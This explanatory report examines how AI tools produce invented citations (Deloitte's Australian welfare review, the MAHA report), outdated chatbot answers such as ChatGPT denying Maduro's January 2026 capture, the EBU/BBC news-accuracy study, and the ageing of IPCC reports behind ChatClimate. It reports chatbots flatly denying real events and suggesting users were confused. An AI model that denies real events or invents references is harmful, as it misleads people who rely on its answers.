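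Even a complete index would help only if chatbots used it. Most people will ask the assistant they already have, which must detect when a question needs a database. The StatGPT team told Nellis and Furness that it hoped to offer the system to companies such as OpenAI and Google, which would pass statistical questions on to it. Developers are also adding their own data sources. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*, from September 2026, announces a version with built-in financial data and access to a firm's existing data subscriptions. This version is for financial firms, so a civil servant or student with an ordinary account would not get the same data.

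## Invented references in reports for governments

The IMF test was an experiment, and nobody acted on the wrong growth figures. But in 2025, journalists and academics found fabricated material in finished government reports, mostly references to books and articles that do not exist. The best-documented case is a review that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which later released its correspondence with the firm under freedom of information law.

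### Deloitte's review of welfare penalties

The department commissioned the review in December 2024 to find out whether its Targeted Compliance Framework followed the law. The framework is a largely automated system that suspends or cuts the welfare payments of job seekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) found that the department could not demonstrate that the framework followed the law. The first version of the report was dated 4 July 2025.

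Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report and alerted the press.

On 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* asked about four works, including two books by Crawford. Deloitte replied to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Its draft press statement, also among the papers the department released, said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources".

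Five days later the newspaper reported another error. Deloitte had quoted a "Justice Davis" on the evidence officials need before they can claim a welfare debt, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's decision in the *Amato* case. The judge's name is Davies, and the consent orders of November 2019 contain neither the quotation nor paragraphs 25 and 26. Rudge thought this was worse than the invented books, because the department was relying on the report to judge whether it was obeying the law.

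Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released. Shortly before delivering the report, Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case. They had also given the tools draft citations and a list of sources, and asked them to complete the citations in the right style. Staff reviewed the output but missed some of the errors.

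Deloitte disclosed a different use of AI in the corrected version of 26 September. It added to the section on methods that the department had agreed to let a tool based on GPT-4o help analyse the system's computer code. The note explaining the corrections does not mention AI. A reader could easily conclude that the code analysis had caused the false references, and press reports often treated the disclosure as an admission that AI had helped write the report.

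The department complained that Deloitte had never told it AI caused the errors, and demanded that the firm return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000. The chief executive of Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that the firm had not followed appropriate review processes.

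### How many references were false

Department staff also looked up the report's footnotes. Their table has 140 entries for the July version, since some footnotes cite two works and others repeat an earlier one. Leaving aside laws and court cases, 24 entries (17%) cite something that staff could not find or that does not exist as described. These entries cover 14 different works, and one of the invented Crawford books accounts for six of them, each with different page numbers. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, similarly describe more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes in the corrected version.

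The 17% figure is rough. Some of the missing items may exist, such as a government factsheet that is no longer online, but the staff also missed some errors. Deloitte's two reports for the department placed the same 2018 article in two different law journals, and the staff marked both references as accurate in the table. The figure comes from one document, which people and AI tools wrote together, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o invents references in general.

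It does give an idea of how much checking is needed. If a share q of the references is false and a reader looks up k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false reference is about

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With 17% of the references invented, looking up ten would turn up at least one fake about 85% of the time. That would take perhaps half an hour, which is very little for a report that cost A$440,000.

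### How a model produces a reference that looks right

A language model that writes a reference from memory continues a pattern it learned in training. Legal footnotes follow a strict format of author, title, publisher and year. This format appears very often in training data, but a particular title may appear only a few times. The model can therefore format a footnote correctly even when it has not stored the title.

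Several of Deloitte's false references contain parts of real ones:

| Reference in the July report | What exists | What the reference got right |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, Federation Press, 2021 | *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, 2017, and a co-written chapter in a Federation Press book of 2021 | Author, publisher, start of a title |
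| Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State", 2024 | "Automation and conditionality: towards 'virtual' social security?" | Author, journal, year, issue |
| Speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" at an Australian legal forum, 15 September 2014 | Speech by Justice Melissa Perry in Cambridge | Surname, date, general subject |
| *Amato v Commonwealth* [2021] FCA 1019 | Consent orders from 2019; the number belongs to a migration case | Name of the case |

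The first row suggests how this can happen. The correct continuation after Crawford's name and "The Rule of Law and" is "the Australian Constitution", but the surrounding text was about welfare administration, which makes "Administrative Justice" likely too. Once the model has written that, a subtitle about Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, fits well. Each step is plausible, but Crawford never wrote the resulting book.

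A reference is correct only if all its parts are. If a model gets each of five parts right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 59% of its references will be entirely correct (0.9⁵). Models are more likely to make errors in references to obscure or recent works than in references to famous ones. Carney's article appeared in 2024, after the original knowledge cutoffs of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so its title was probably not in MyAssist's training data.

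Deloitte's prompt made this worse by asking the tools to complete the citations as well as format them. A model can complete a citation by making up plausible details. Ordinary reference software cannot invent a title because it copies the title from a stored record.

However, completing and formatting citations may not explain all the false references. One was to a 2012 article by Carolyn Adams about lessons from the social security system. Deloitte replaced it with an article she published in a different journal in 2014, on the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. Tidying up a reference to the 2014 article seems unlikely to have produced the false one. The draft may already have contained a false reference, or Deloitte may have looked for a substitute afterwards.

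### The "Make America Healthy Again" report and cases from 2026

In May 2025, a few weeks before Deloitte delivered its report, a US government commission that included the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health called "Make America Healthy Again". It cited 522 studies, according to Fortune's *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist* (2025). The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of one of them, confirmed to McDuffie and Benadjaoud (2025, *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies*) that she had not written it.

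The false citations are therefore well established, but the use of AI is an inference. Experts told Tuquero (2025, *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*) that nonexistent titles and misdescribed papers are hallmarks of AI-generated text. The White House blamed "formatting issues" (AllSides, 2025, *Trump administration 'MAHA' health report cited nonexistent studies*). The experts' inference is reasonable because the errors look much like those of Deloitte, which did name the tools it had used, but people can also garble or make up references.

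Seven false references out of 522 is 1.3%, so a spot check of ten would have found at least one about 13% of the time. A lower rate of invented references makes a report more accurate, but the remaining ones are harder to catch.

In October 2026, Western Australia sought a refund from Deloitte over an AI-aided university report with fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Two months earlier, the *Guardian* had examined a report on age-verification technology that the Australian government published in 2025 to support its social media ban for children under 16. A Czech summary of that analysis, *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (Týden.cz, 2026), describes six faulty citations. Some of their digital object identifiers, the permanent codes publishers give articles, led to nothing or to a different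 article.

The British organisation behind the age-verification report at first denied using AI. It later said it had used ChatGPT to rework and shorten some paragraphs, but not to produce the citations. Even if this is true, AI could still have caused the invented references, because a model that rewrites a paragraph can change any reference in it. Deloitte had also used its AI tools for what it regarded as routine editing.

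### When the findings can stand without the references

Deloitte maintained that its corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations, and the department said the substance of the review remained. Whether they are right depends on whether each finding still has enough evidence to support it without the false references.

Deloitte's main finding passes this test. The firm interviewed officials and compared 368 rules with the code of the department's computer system, and concluded that the department could not trace the system's rules back to legislation. The invented Crawford book appeared in a footnote to a general passage on why traceability matters. Removing the book takes some academic support from that passage but does not affect the interviews or the code analysis.

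The defence is much weaker for the *Amato* passage. Only a court's own words can support a statement about what it decided, so Deloitte had to rewrite its summary of the case. This contradicts its initial assurance that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list.

Deloitte had cited Carney's article to support its recommendation to build the system from separate, flexible modules. The newspaper pointed out that the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and replied that flexible modules would make it easier to treat people individually. That may be a good argument for the recommendation, but it is Deloitte's own, and correcting the article's title does not mean that Carney supports it.

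Replacing a false reference with a real one doesn't fully repair the damage. A writer who searches for a source that agrees with an existing conclusion will often find one, whether or not the conclusion is correct. The new source shows that somebody holds the view, but it cannot have informed the original analysis. The new reference also needs checking. One of the footnotes added in Deloitte's corrected version dates the proceedings of a 2021 conference to 2001. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published another corrected version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

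Rudge, quoted in Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because its conclusions agreed with other evidence. Austaxpolicy notes, for example, that Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman had found that cancelling payments under the framework was unlawful. This agreement is a good reason to believe the conclusions, but a weaker defence of the report. The department had bought the report as independent assurance, and it adds little if readers trust it only where somebody else has found the same thing.

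The American report had to change more. The corrected version replaces the fake citations with sources that support the findings, but it also presents some of those findings differently, as Tuquero describes. The faulty citations in the age-verification report probably matter less than they would in a literature review, because most of the report rests on the organisation's own tests of existing products. They matter more for the chapter on emerging technologies, which relies on published research.

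### Why outdated references are harder to catch

Looking up an invented reference is usually enough to expose it, but someone has to do it. Three days before Deloitte delivered its report, a department official sent the firm a list of broken footnote links, headed "formatting issues". The invented Crawford books had no links to test, so this check did not detect them.

A reader also has to check that the source matches the report's description of it. The case number Deloitte gave for *Amato* leads to a real judgment, and some of the identifiers in the age-verification report lead to real articles, so someone who only confirmed that the number or link worked would have missed the error.

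Outdated references can pass this check even when it is done carefully. In one of its reports, Deloitte cited the Australian government's risk management policy of July 2014, which the government had last updated in November 2022. The policy is real, the title is correct and the link leads to an official page. Many old statistics pass in the same way, since they often come from a page that once supported them. Readers have to check whether a newer version exists, which may not be clear from the old document.

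## Chatbots and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026

Events only a few hours old can make a chatbot's answer outdated. Early on Saturday, 3 January 2026, US forces struck Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro.

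ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was still in power, according to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, replied that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini searched the web and reported the capture.

The claim that Maduro was in power was outdated, since it had been true the day before. ChatGPT also fabricated an explanation for why anyone would ask, wrongly suggesting that the user had confused real events with dramatic descriptions of them.

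### Old training data or a missed search

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When they gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blamed search routing, the automatic decision whether to answer from memory or search the web.

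The comparison is persuasive because the cutoff was presumably the same on both days, so it can't explain why the answer changed. The four chatbots' answers on Saturday support the same conclusion. No model's training data could have included an event from that morning, yet two of the four answered correctly.

For an event after the cutoff, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

P(correct) = r · c

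where r is the chance that the system searches and c is the chance that a search leads to a correct answer. The Tow Center's explanation is that r was too low on Saturday. But a low c would have produced the same denial, and c may well have risen by Monday, when far more articles about the capture were online.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, points out that accurate reports already existed when Wired asked the chatbots. Claude and Gemini answered correctly, so some search tools could find those reports. But ChatGPT uses its own search providers, which may have been slower to pick up the news.

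ChatGPT also seems to have recovered well before Monday. Marcus got correct answers a couple of hours after the failure and concluded that OpenAI had patched the problem. Slashdot readers also reported correct answers that afternoon, although anonymous comments are weak evidence. If OpenAI did make a change, it may have been to the routing of questions about Venezuela, and both explanations would then be right.

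Chance could also have contributed. If ChatGPT had a 50% chance of searching on each day and every search succeeded, it would fail on Saturday and succeed on Monday a quarter of the time without any change to the system. A record of its searches from Saturday morning would show whether it had searched at all.

### How search routing works

A web search uses computing resources and makes the user wait, so chatbots do not run one for every question. According to CJR, their routing systems weigh signals in the prompt and its context, but companies do not disclose how. The rules probably differ between products and change often.

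OpenAI's public description of how ChatGPT searches the web is brief. ChatGPT searches automatically if a question "might benefit from information on the web", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search*. It then typically rewrites the question as one or more short queries, reads the results and may send more specific queries. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI distinguishes quick lookups of a single fact from questions that need several sources and might take several minutes. Anthropic publishes Claude's main standing instructions, but the software developer Simon Willison found that the guidelines for web search are in a separate part that the company does not publish.

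A sensible router would search whenever

p · L > C

where p is the estimated chance that the model's memory is out of date, L is the harm an outdated answer would do, and C is the cost of searching, including the wait. This is a simplification, since nobody outside the companies knows the actual rules, but it shows why surprising events are difficult. If the estimate of p comes from a model with an old picture of the world, it will be too low exactly when that picture has just changed. A question about today's oil price obviously needs current data. A question about why one country invaded another could be about history, and a model with no record of the invasion may treat it as a mistake to correct.

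Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer gave Wired a different explanation for its failure, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that Perplexity devoted fewer computing resources to the question, so the answer may have relied on old data. The answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". That date could have come from a search that found only pages published shortly before the raid, or the model could have made it up.

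Users can raise r to 1 by selecting search themselves, but they first have to suspect that they need it. Employees may not have the option, because OpenAI lets workplace administrators switch web search off. Some organisations can instead choose a version that uses pages OpenAI has already indexed and stored, according to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. OpenAI intends it for organisations with strict compliance rules, which could well include banks and ministries. An analyst at one of these might therefore get older information than a member of the public with a free account.

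Wired advises users to remember that chatbots are often "stuck in the past." CJR objects that this makes users responsible for a decision they cannot see or control. It calls the failure a product defect, because the companies advertise web search as the way to keep answers current. Wired's description is accurate for the language model alone, but people use the whole product, and a product with web search should have been able to answer this question.

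### Why a denial is worse than "I don't know"

ChatGPT's denial treated the absence of the event from its training data as evidence that the event had not happened. Bayes' rule shows when this is reasonable:

odds after = odds before × P(no record | event) / P(no record | no event)

The training data would almost certainly mention a famous event from years before the cutoff, such as a US invasion of Venezuela in 2015, so the lack of any record is strong evidence that there wasn't one. For an event after the cutoff, the model would have no record whether or not it happened, so the missing record should not change the model's odds that it did. A question about why a president was captured should then raise those odds somewhat, because people rarely ask that unless they have heard that he was.

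A chatbot's denial may persuade someone assessing geopolitical risk to discard the news report that prompted their question, whereas "I don't know" would leave them with the report and a reason to look for a second one. ChatGPT and Perplexity both mentioned misinformation as a possible source of the user's belief, which would have sounded plausible that day. The capture was real, but the EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that some of the viral photos of Maduro under guard were AI-generated.

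Developers have good reasons to make chatbots sceptical. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested eleven leading chatbots that January on ten false claims in the news and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that in a later test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR, popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. However, a chatbot that denied every surprising claim would get a perfect score on a test made up only of false claims. A test would also have to include surprising news that is true to catch the error ChatGPT made about Maduro.

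Developers can also tell a model how to handle claims it cannot check. The February and April 2026 instructions in Anthropic's *System Prompts* tell Claude to avoid "agreeing with or denying" claims about events after its cutoff, since it can't verify them when search is off. Anthropic has also added notices about individual events. According to Willison, one notice kept an earlier model from denying that Donald Trump was president. Another tells Claude not to deny that Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026. Such notices cover only events the developer has thought of, so they could not have helped in the first hours after the raid.

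### From the denial to advice on bonds and oil

Suppose that an investor who held Venezuelan government bonds had asked ChatGPT that Saturday whether to sell them when markets opened on Monday. If the country was not paying its creditors, the value of the bonds would depend mainly on what a future settlement might pay:

value = q · N + (1 − q) · S

Here q is the chance of a settlement with a new government, N is the bonds' value in that case, and S is their value if the old stand-off continued. A model that starts from the outdated premise that Maduro is in power will use a value of q from before the raid. It could then reason soundly at every step, conclude that a settlement is unlikely, and recommend selling.

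The denial would not necessarily make the advice too pessimistic. The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported Trump's statement that the United States would "run" Venezuela, while Republic World (2026) reported that Maduro's top allies still held power there. The raid could therefore have changed N and S as well as q, and an investor would have had to reconsider all three.

An oil buyer who asked about threats to supply could have run into the same problem. A model with outdated knowledge might have listed US military action as an unlikely risk on the day it happened. The advice might not have mentioned Maduro at all, leaving the buyer no obvious fact to check. If the buyer had written "now that Maduro is gone", a model that responded as ChatGPT did would have replaced the only up-to-date premise in the conversation with an outdated one.

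### The EBU and BBC study

Wired's test covered one question. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a much larger study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, measured how often answers about the news contained serious errors. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding opinions that the source did not contain).

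| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's poor result came mostly from sourcing problems. The four chatbots had similar accuracy, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers and 20% overall. Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems, according to the study, but the 20% also includes invented quotations and other mistakes.

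Several of these errors concerned office-holders. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer, so it had evidently retrieved or recalled the new fact without using it. Better routing would not prevent this kind of error. In another answer, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

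Answers about changing stories had significant issues more often than answers about settled facts. Excluding sourcing issues, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The study also recorded a denial much like the one about Maduro. When Portugal's public broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this "a misconception" and suggested that science fiction films might have caused the confusion. Two astronauts had arrived at the International Space Station in June 2024 for a planned eight days and stayed just over nine months. The BBC lists Gemini 2.5 Flash as the version it tested, and in LLMLagBench that model scored zero on events from July 2024 onwards. If the Portuguese broadcaster used the same version, Gemini probably answered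 from training data that contained little or nothing about the delay.

The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Users would therefore rarely have received an admission of ignorance instead of a wrong answer.

The 45% figure may not apply to everyday use. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave it an extra way to fail on sourcing. That request may also have triggered searches that an ordinary question would not, so the study could understate routing errors. The raters worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were using, and may have judged mistakes about that journalism more harshly than other readers would.

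In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round, in December 2024, to 37% in the second. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. The rounds covered 362 and 237 answers, so the standard error of each difference is about four percentage points. The overall improvement is therefore probably real, but the improvement in accuracy could be due to chance. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, which may have hidden part of the progress.

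In July 2026 the EBU still cited the October 2025 study when it called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of their answers about news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). All four assistants have changed since the study tested them, so its error rates are a poor guide to current products. However, the share of respondents who use chatbots for news rose from 7% in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey to 10% in its 2026 survey.

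## Climate advice grounded in a fixed set of reports

A developer can give a chatbot a fixed collection of trusted documents rather than rely on it to search the web at the right moment. For climate questions, an obvious choice is reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews published research. In *chatClimate*, Vaghefi, Wang and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) to address both outdated and invented answers.

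### How ChatClimate worked

The team converted the AR6 PDFs into text and cut it into short passages. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a vector, processed each passage, and the software stored the vectors in a database. When a user asked a question, the software turned it into a vector q and compared it with the vector d of a passage by multiplying their components and adding up the results:

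similarity = q · d = Σ qᵢ · dᵢ

It then placed the five most similar passages, with their page numbers, above the question and sent everything to GPT-4. The score measures similarity of meaning, so an old passage can rank as high as a new one.

Vaghefi and colleagues put 13 questions to three versions. The first, GPT-4 by itself, received only the question. The standalone version also received the five passages and had to answer using only those. The hybrid version could also use GPT-4's memory, but had to label which parts came from AR6 and which from "in-house knowledge". AR6 authors on the team scored the answers for accuracy from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table shows the first five questions.

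| Question | Hybrid | Passages only | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it still possible to limit warming to 1.5 °C? | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| When will we reach 1.5 °C? | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| What does overshoot mean? | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Can we avoid overshooting 1.5 °C? | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Have emissions reductions fallen for some countries? | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The hybrid version was the most accurate overall, but the comparison was not quite fair to GPT-4 used on its own. GPT-4's instructions did not mention climate, so it explained what "overshoot" means in ecology, economics, engineering and physics. The raters had also helped to build the system, and the citations would have shown them which answers used AR6.

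The question about when warming will reach 1.5 °C better shows what the retrieved passages added. All three versions gave the same range, 2030 to 2052, so retrieval supplied a citation but not a newer fact. A recent document can also pass on an outdated statement. The retrieved AR6 passage was reporting the conclusion of a 2018 IPCC special report, but both ChatClimate versions cited the range simply as AR6.

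### What newer models know about climate

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so ChatClimate's scores are mainly of historical interest. ChatClimate's logs are still useful because they contain thousands of questions from real users. *CLINB* (Chen Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) uses questions selected from these logs on six topics, including extreme weather, climate finance and ways to cut emissions. Climate scientists finalised a marking guide for each question. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, answered without web search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers in pairs.

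The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, which also rank chess players. On the usual scale, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is the rating. GPT-5 scored 1150 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1135. Answers that people, mostly PhD students and postdocs, had written with help from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 945. GPT-5 would therefore beat these assisted answers about three times in four.

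Human judges were less certain. PhD-level experts rated GPT-5 below the assisted answers, 906 to 1015. The researchers suspect that these experts had grown used to Gemini's style while preparing the data. Senior climate scientists who judged 72 of the disputed pairs again rated GPT-5 higher, but each rating had a margin of error of about 115 points. All three groups rated GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 above the assisted answers for knowledge, overall, or both, except that the PhD-level experts rated GPT-5 lower overall.

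References were a clearer weakness. Chen Huebscher and colleagues report that models invented 10% to 25% of their references, with OpenAI's o3 at the top of that range. The researchers tested whether each link led to a valid page, so some "invented" references could point to real pages that have since moved. The test would miss references that lead to a real but irrelevant page, as one of Deloitte's did.

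In 2023, a fixed set of reports could supply both knowledge that a model lacked and a source for checking its answers. For models like these, the source is the more important benefit.

Later systems also use sources beyond a single set of reports. According to *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), ClimSight combines a language model with climate model databases to make local projections. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) combines climate literature with live data analysis.

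In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 climate scientists a Gemini assistant with about 1,660 papers on the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. The scientists could add newer papers by searching for them or uploading them. They wrote a report of about 8,000 words in 46.5 logged hours and estimated that such work would normally take 100 to 200 hours. The study had no comparison group, and the scientists were among its authors.

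The assistant's draft sections cited 26 references, compared with 79 in the scientists' versions. The assistant sometimes struggled to combine numbers from different papers, overlooked caveats and made mistakes when renumbering references. Experts still needed to check the text even though the assistant had the right documents.

### The cutoff of a collection

Each of AR6's three main parts also has a cutoff, the date by which journals had to have accepted the research it covers. The IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021) lists these dates, and the table shows how many years have passed since each date. The last column uses the four possible timetables for the next reports, which Bomzan (2026) describes in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

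| Part of AR6 | Literature deadline | Age in April 2023 | Age in December 2026 | Age when its successor appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 31 January 2021 | 2.2 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 to 7.3 years |
| Impacts and adaptation | 1 September 2021 | 1.6 years | 5.3 years | 6.9 to 7.6 years |
| Cutting emissions | 11 October 2021 | 1.5 years | 5.2 years | 6.9 to 7.8 years |

These dates could slip further. Governments put off a decision on the timetable again this month, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The data in a report can also be older than its literature deadline. For example, the main global emissions figures in the part on cutting emissions ended in 2019.

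When ChatClimate launched, AR6 was about as recent as GPT-4's training data, and partly newer. Current models have more recent training data than AR6. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has a declared cutoff of June 2026, so instructing it to answer only from AR6 would exclude almost five years of later research that it may have learned about. Readers could still check its answers against a page of the report, but those answers would be based on older research.

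Like the ageing benchmarks described earlier, tests based on IPCC reports can reward outdated answers. *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* (2026) describes an evaluation for climate language models that scores answers partly by how closely they resemble 94,928 passages from IPCC reports.

### The remaining carbon budget

The remaining carbon budget shows how much this can matter. It is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO₂) the world can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying within a temperature limit. Forster, Walsh and colleagues update it every year with methods based on AR6. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) gives 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. This is 370 billion less than the 500 billion AR6 gave from the start of 2020.

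The calculation starts from the warming that is still "available" for CO₂:

budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other causes) / warming per tonne of CO₂ − adjustments

Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24 °C in 2016 to 2025, and Forster and colleagues expect other causes, such as methane and changes in air pollution, to add 0.10 °C. That leaves 0.16 °C before warming reaches 1.5 °C. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, this allows about 360 billion tonnes of emissions from the middle of that decade. The researchers then subtract the 213 billion tonnes the world emitted in the second half of the decade and 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. These rounded inputs give slightly more than the published estimate of 130 billion tonnes.

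Dividing each budget by the 2025 emissions of 42 billion tonnes shows how long it would last:

| Figure used as the budget from 2026 | Billion tonnes of CO₂ | Years at 2025 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| AR6 figure, as if it were current | 500 | 11.9 |
| AR6 figure minus emissions in 2020 to 2025 | 250 | 6.0 |
| 2026 update | 130 | 3.1 |

If a chatbot used the AR6 figure without adjusting for its 2020 starting date, its answer to a finance ministry would be almost twelve years. Subtracting the roughly 250 billion tonnes emitted since then would still give nearly double the updated budget. The other 120 billion tonnes of the reduction come from revised methods and estimates, which nobody can work out from AR6 and a list of annual emissions.

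Aerosols account for most of this revision, around 100 billion tonnes. These tiny airborne particles cool the climate overall, and newer models suggest that cleaner air will reveal more of the warming they now mask, which leaves less room for CO₂ emissions. Newer emissions scenarios removed about 10 billion tonnes, and higher recent warming removed a few tens of billions. These figures are approximate, so they add up to slightly more than 120 billion.

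The updated budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, depending on how far the world cuts emissions other than CO₂. That uncertainty is larger than the revision, so 3.1 years is not a precise deadline. The figure is also not a forecast of when warming will reach 1.5 °C. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-induced warming was 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate, it would reach 1.5 °C around 2030, the start of the range that ChatClimate gave.

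The update is also becoming outdated. If emissions have continued at the 2025 rate, the world has used about 39 billion of the 130 billion tonnes, or 30%, as of early December 2026.

### The United States and the climate treaties

Climate advice also rests on political premises, which can change suddenly. The most important treaties here are the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, which is the basis for international climate talks, and the Paris Agreement of 2015, which operates under it. On 27 January 2025, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement, effective a year later, according to a formal treaty notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). It gave notice of its withdrawal from the convention on 27 February 2026, effective 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

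| Date | Paris Agreement | UN climate convention |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2021, last AR6 literature deadline | Member | Member |
| 27 January 2025 | Member, notice given | Member |
| 27 January 2026 | Not a member | Member |
| 27 February 2026 | Not a member | Member, notice given |
| 27 February 2027 | Not a member | Not a member |

In December 2026 the United States is therefore outside the Paris Agreement but still in the convention. A chatbot that relies on sources from 2021 may answer that the country belongs to both, while one that relies on headlines from early 2026 may answer that it has left both. UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), for example, referred to the "U.S. withdrawal" on 8 January, seven weeks before the formal notice. Both answers are wrong now, but the second will become correct in February 2027 unless the United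 States reverses its decision.

The three parts of AR6 have different literature deadlines. The United States had left the Paris Agreement once before and rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to Harvard Law School. That was 19 days after the deadline for the physical science part but months before the deadlines for the other two, so accurate papers in the same collection could disagree about whether the country was a member.

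After the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement, the Biden administration pledged to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 50 to 52%. A language model could build that pledge into a forecast of American gas demand without mentioning it.

### Which climate facts age slowly

There is still a strong case for a collection like AR6. Its physical science part had 234 authors and editors, cited over 14,000 references and received about 78,000 review comments. Few web pages get nearly as much scrutiny. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) also found that AR6's mix of topics closely matches people's needs. And a page reference lets a reader check an answer in a minute or two.

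For many questions, the report's age hardly matters. Definitions, such as that of overshoot, and basic physical relationships rarely change. Forster and colleagues, for example, still rely on AR6's finding that warming rises almost in proportion to total CO₂ emissions. Figures for a completed period, such as the 20 centimetres that sea level rose between 1901 and 2018, are also fairly safe, although scientists may revise them.

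Figures for current levels go out of date faster, but often slowly enough that an old one is still roughly right. The concentration of CO₂ in the air rose from about 410 parts per million in 2019 to 425.6 in 2025, an increase of less than 4%. Human-induced warming is rising by about 2% of its present level each year.

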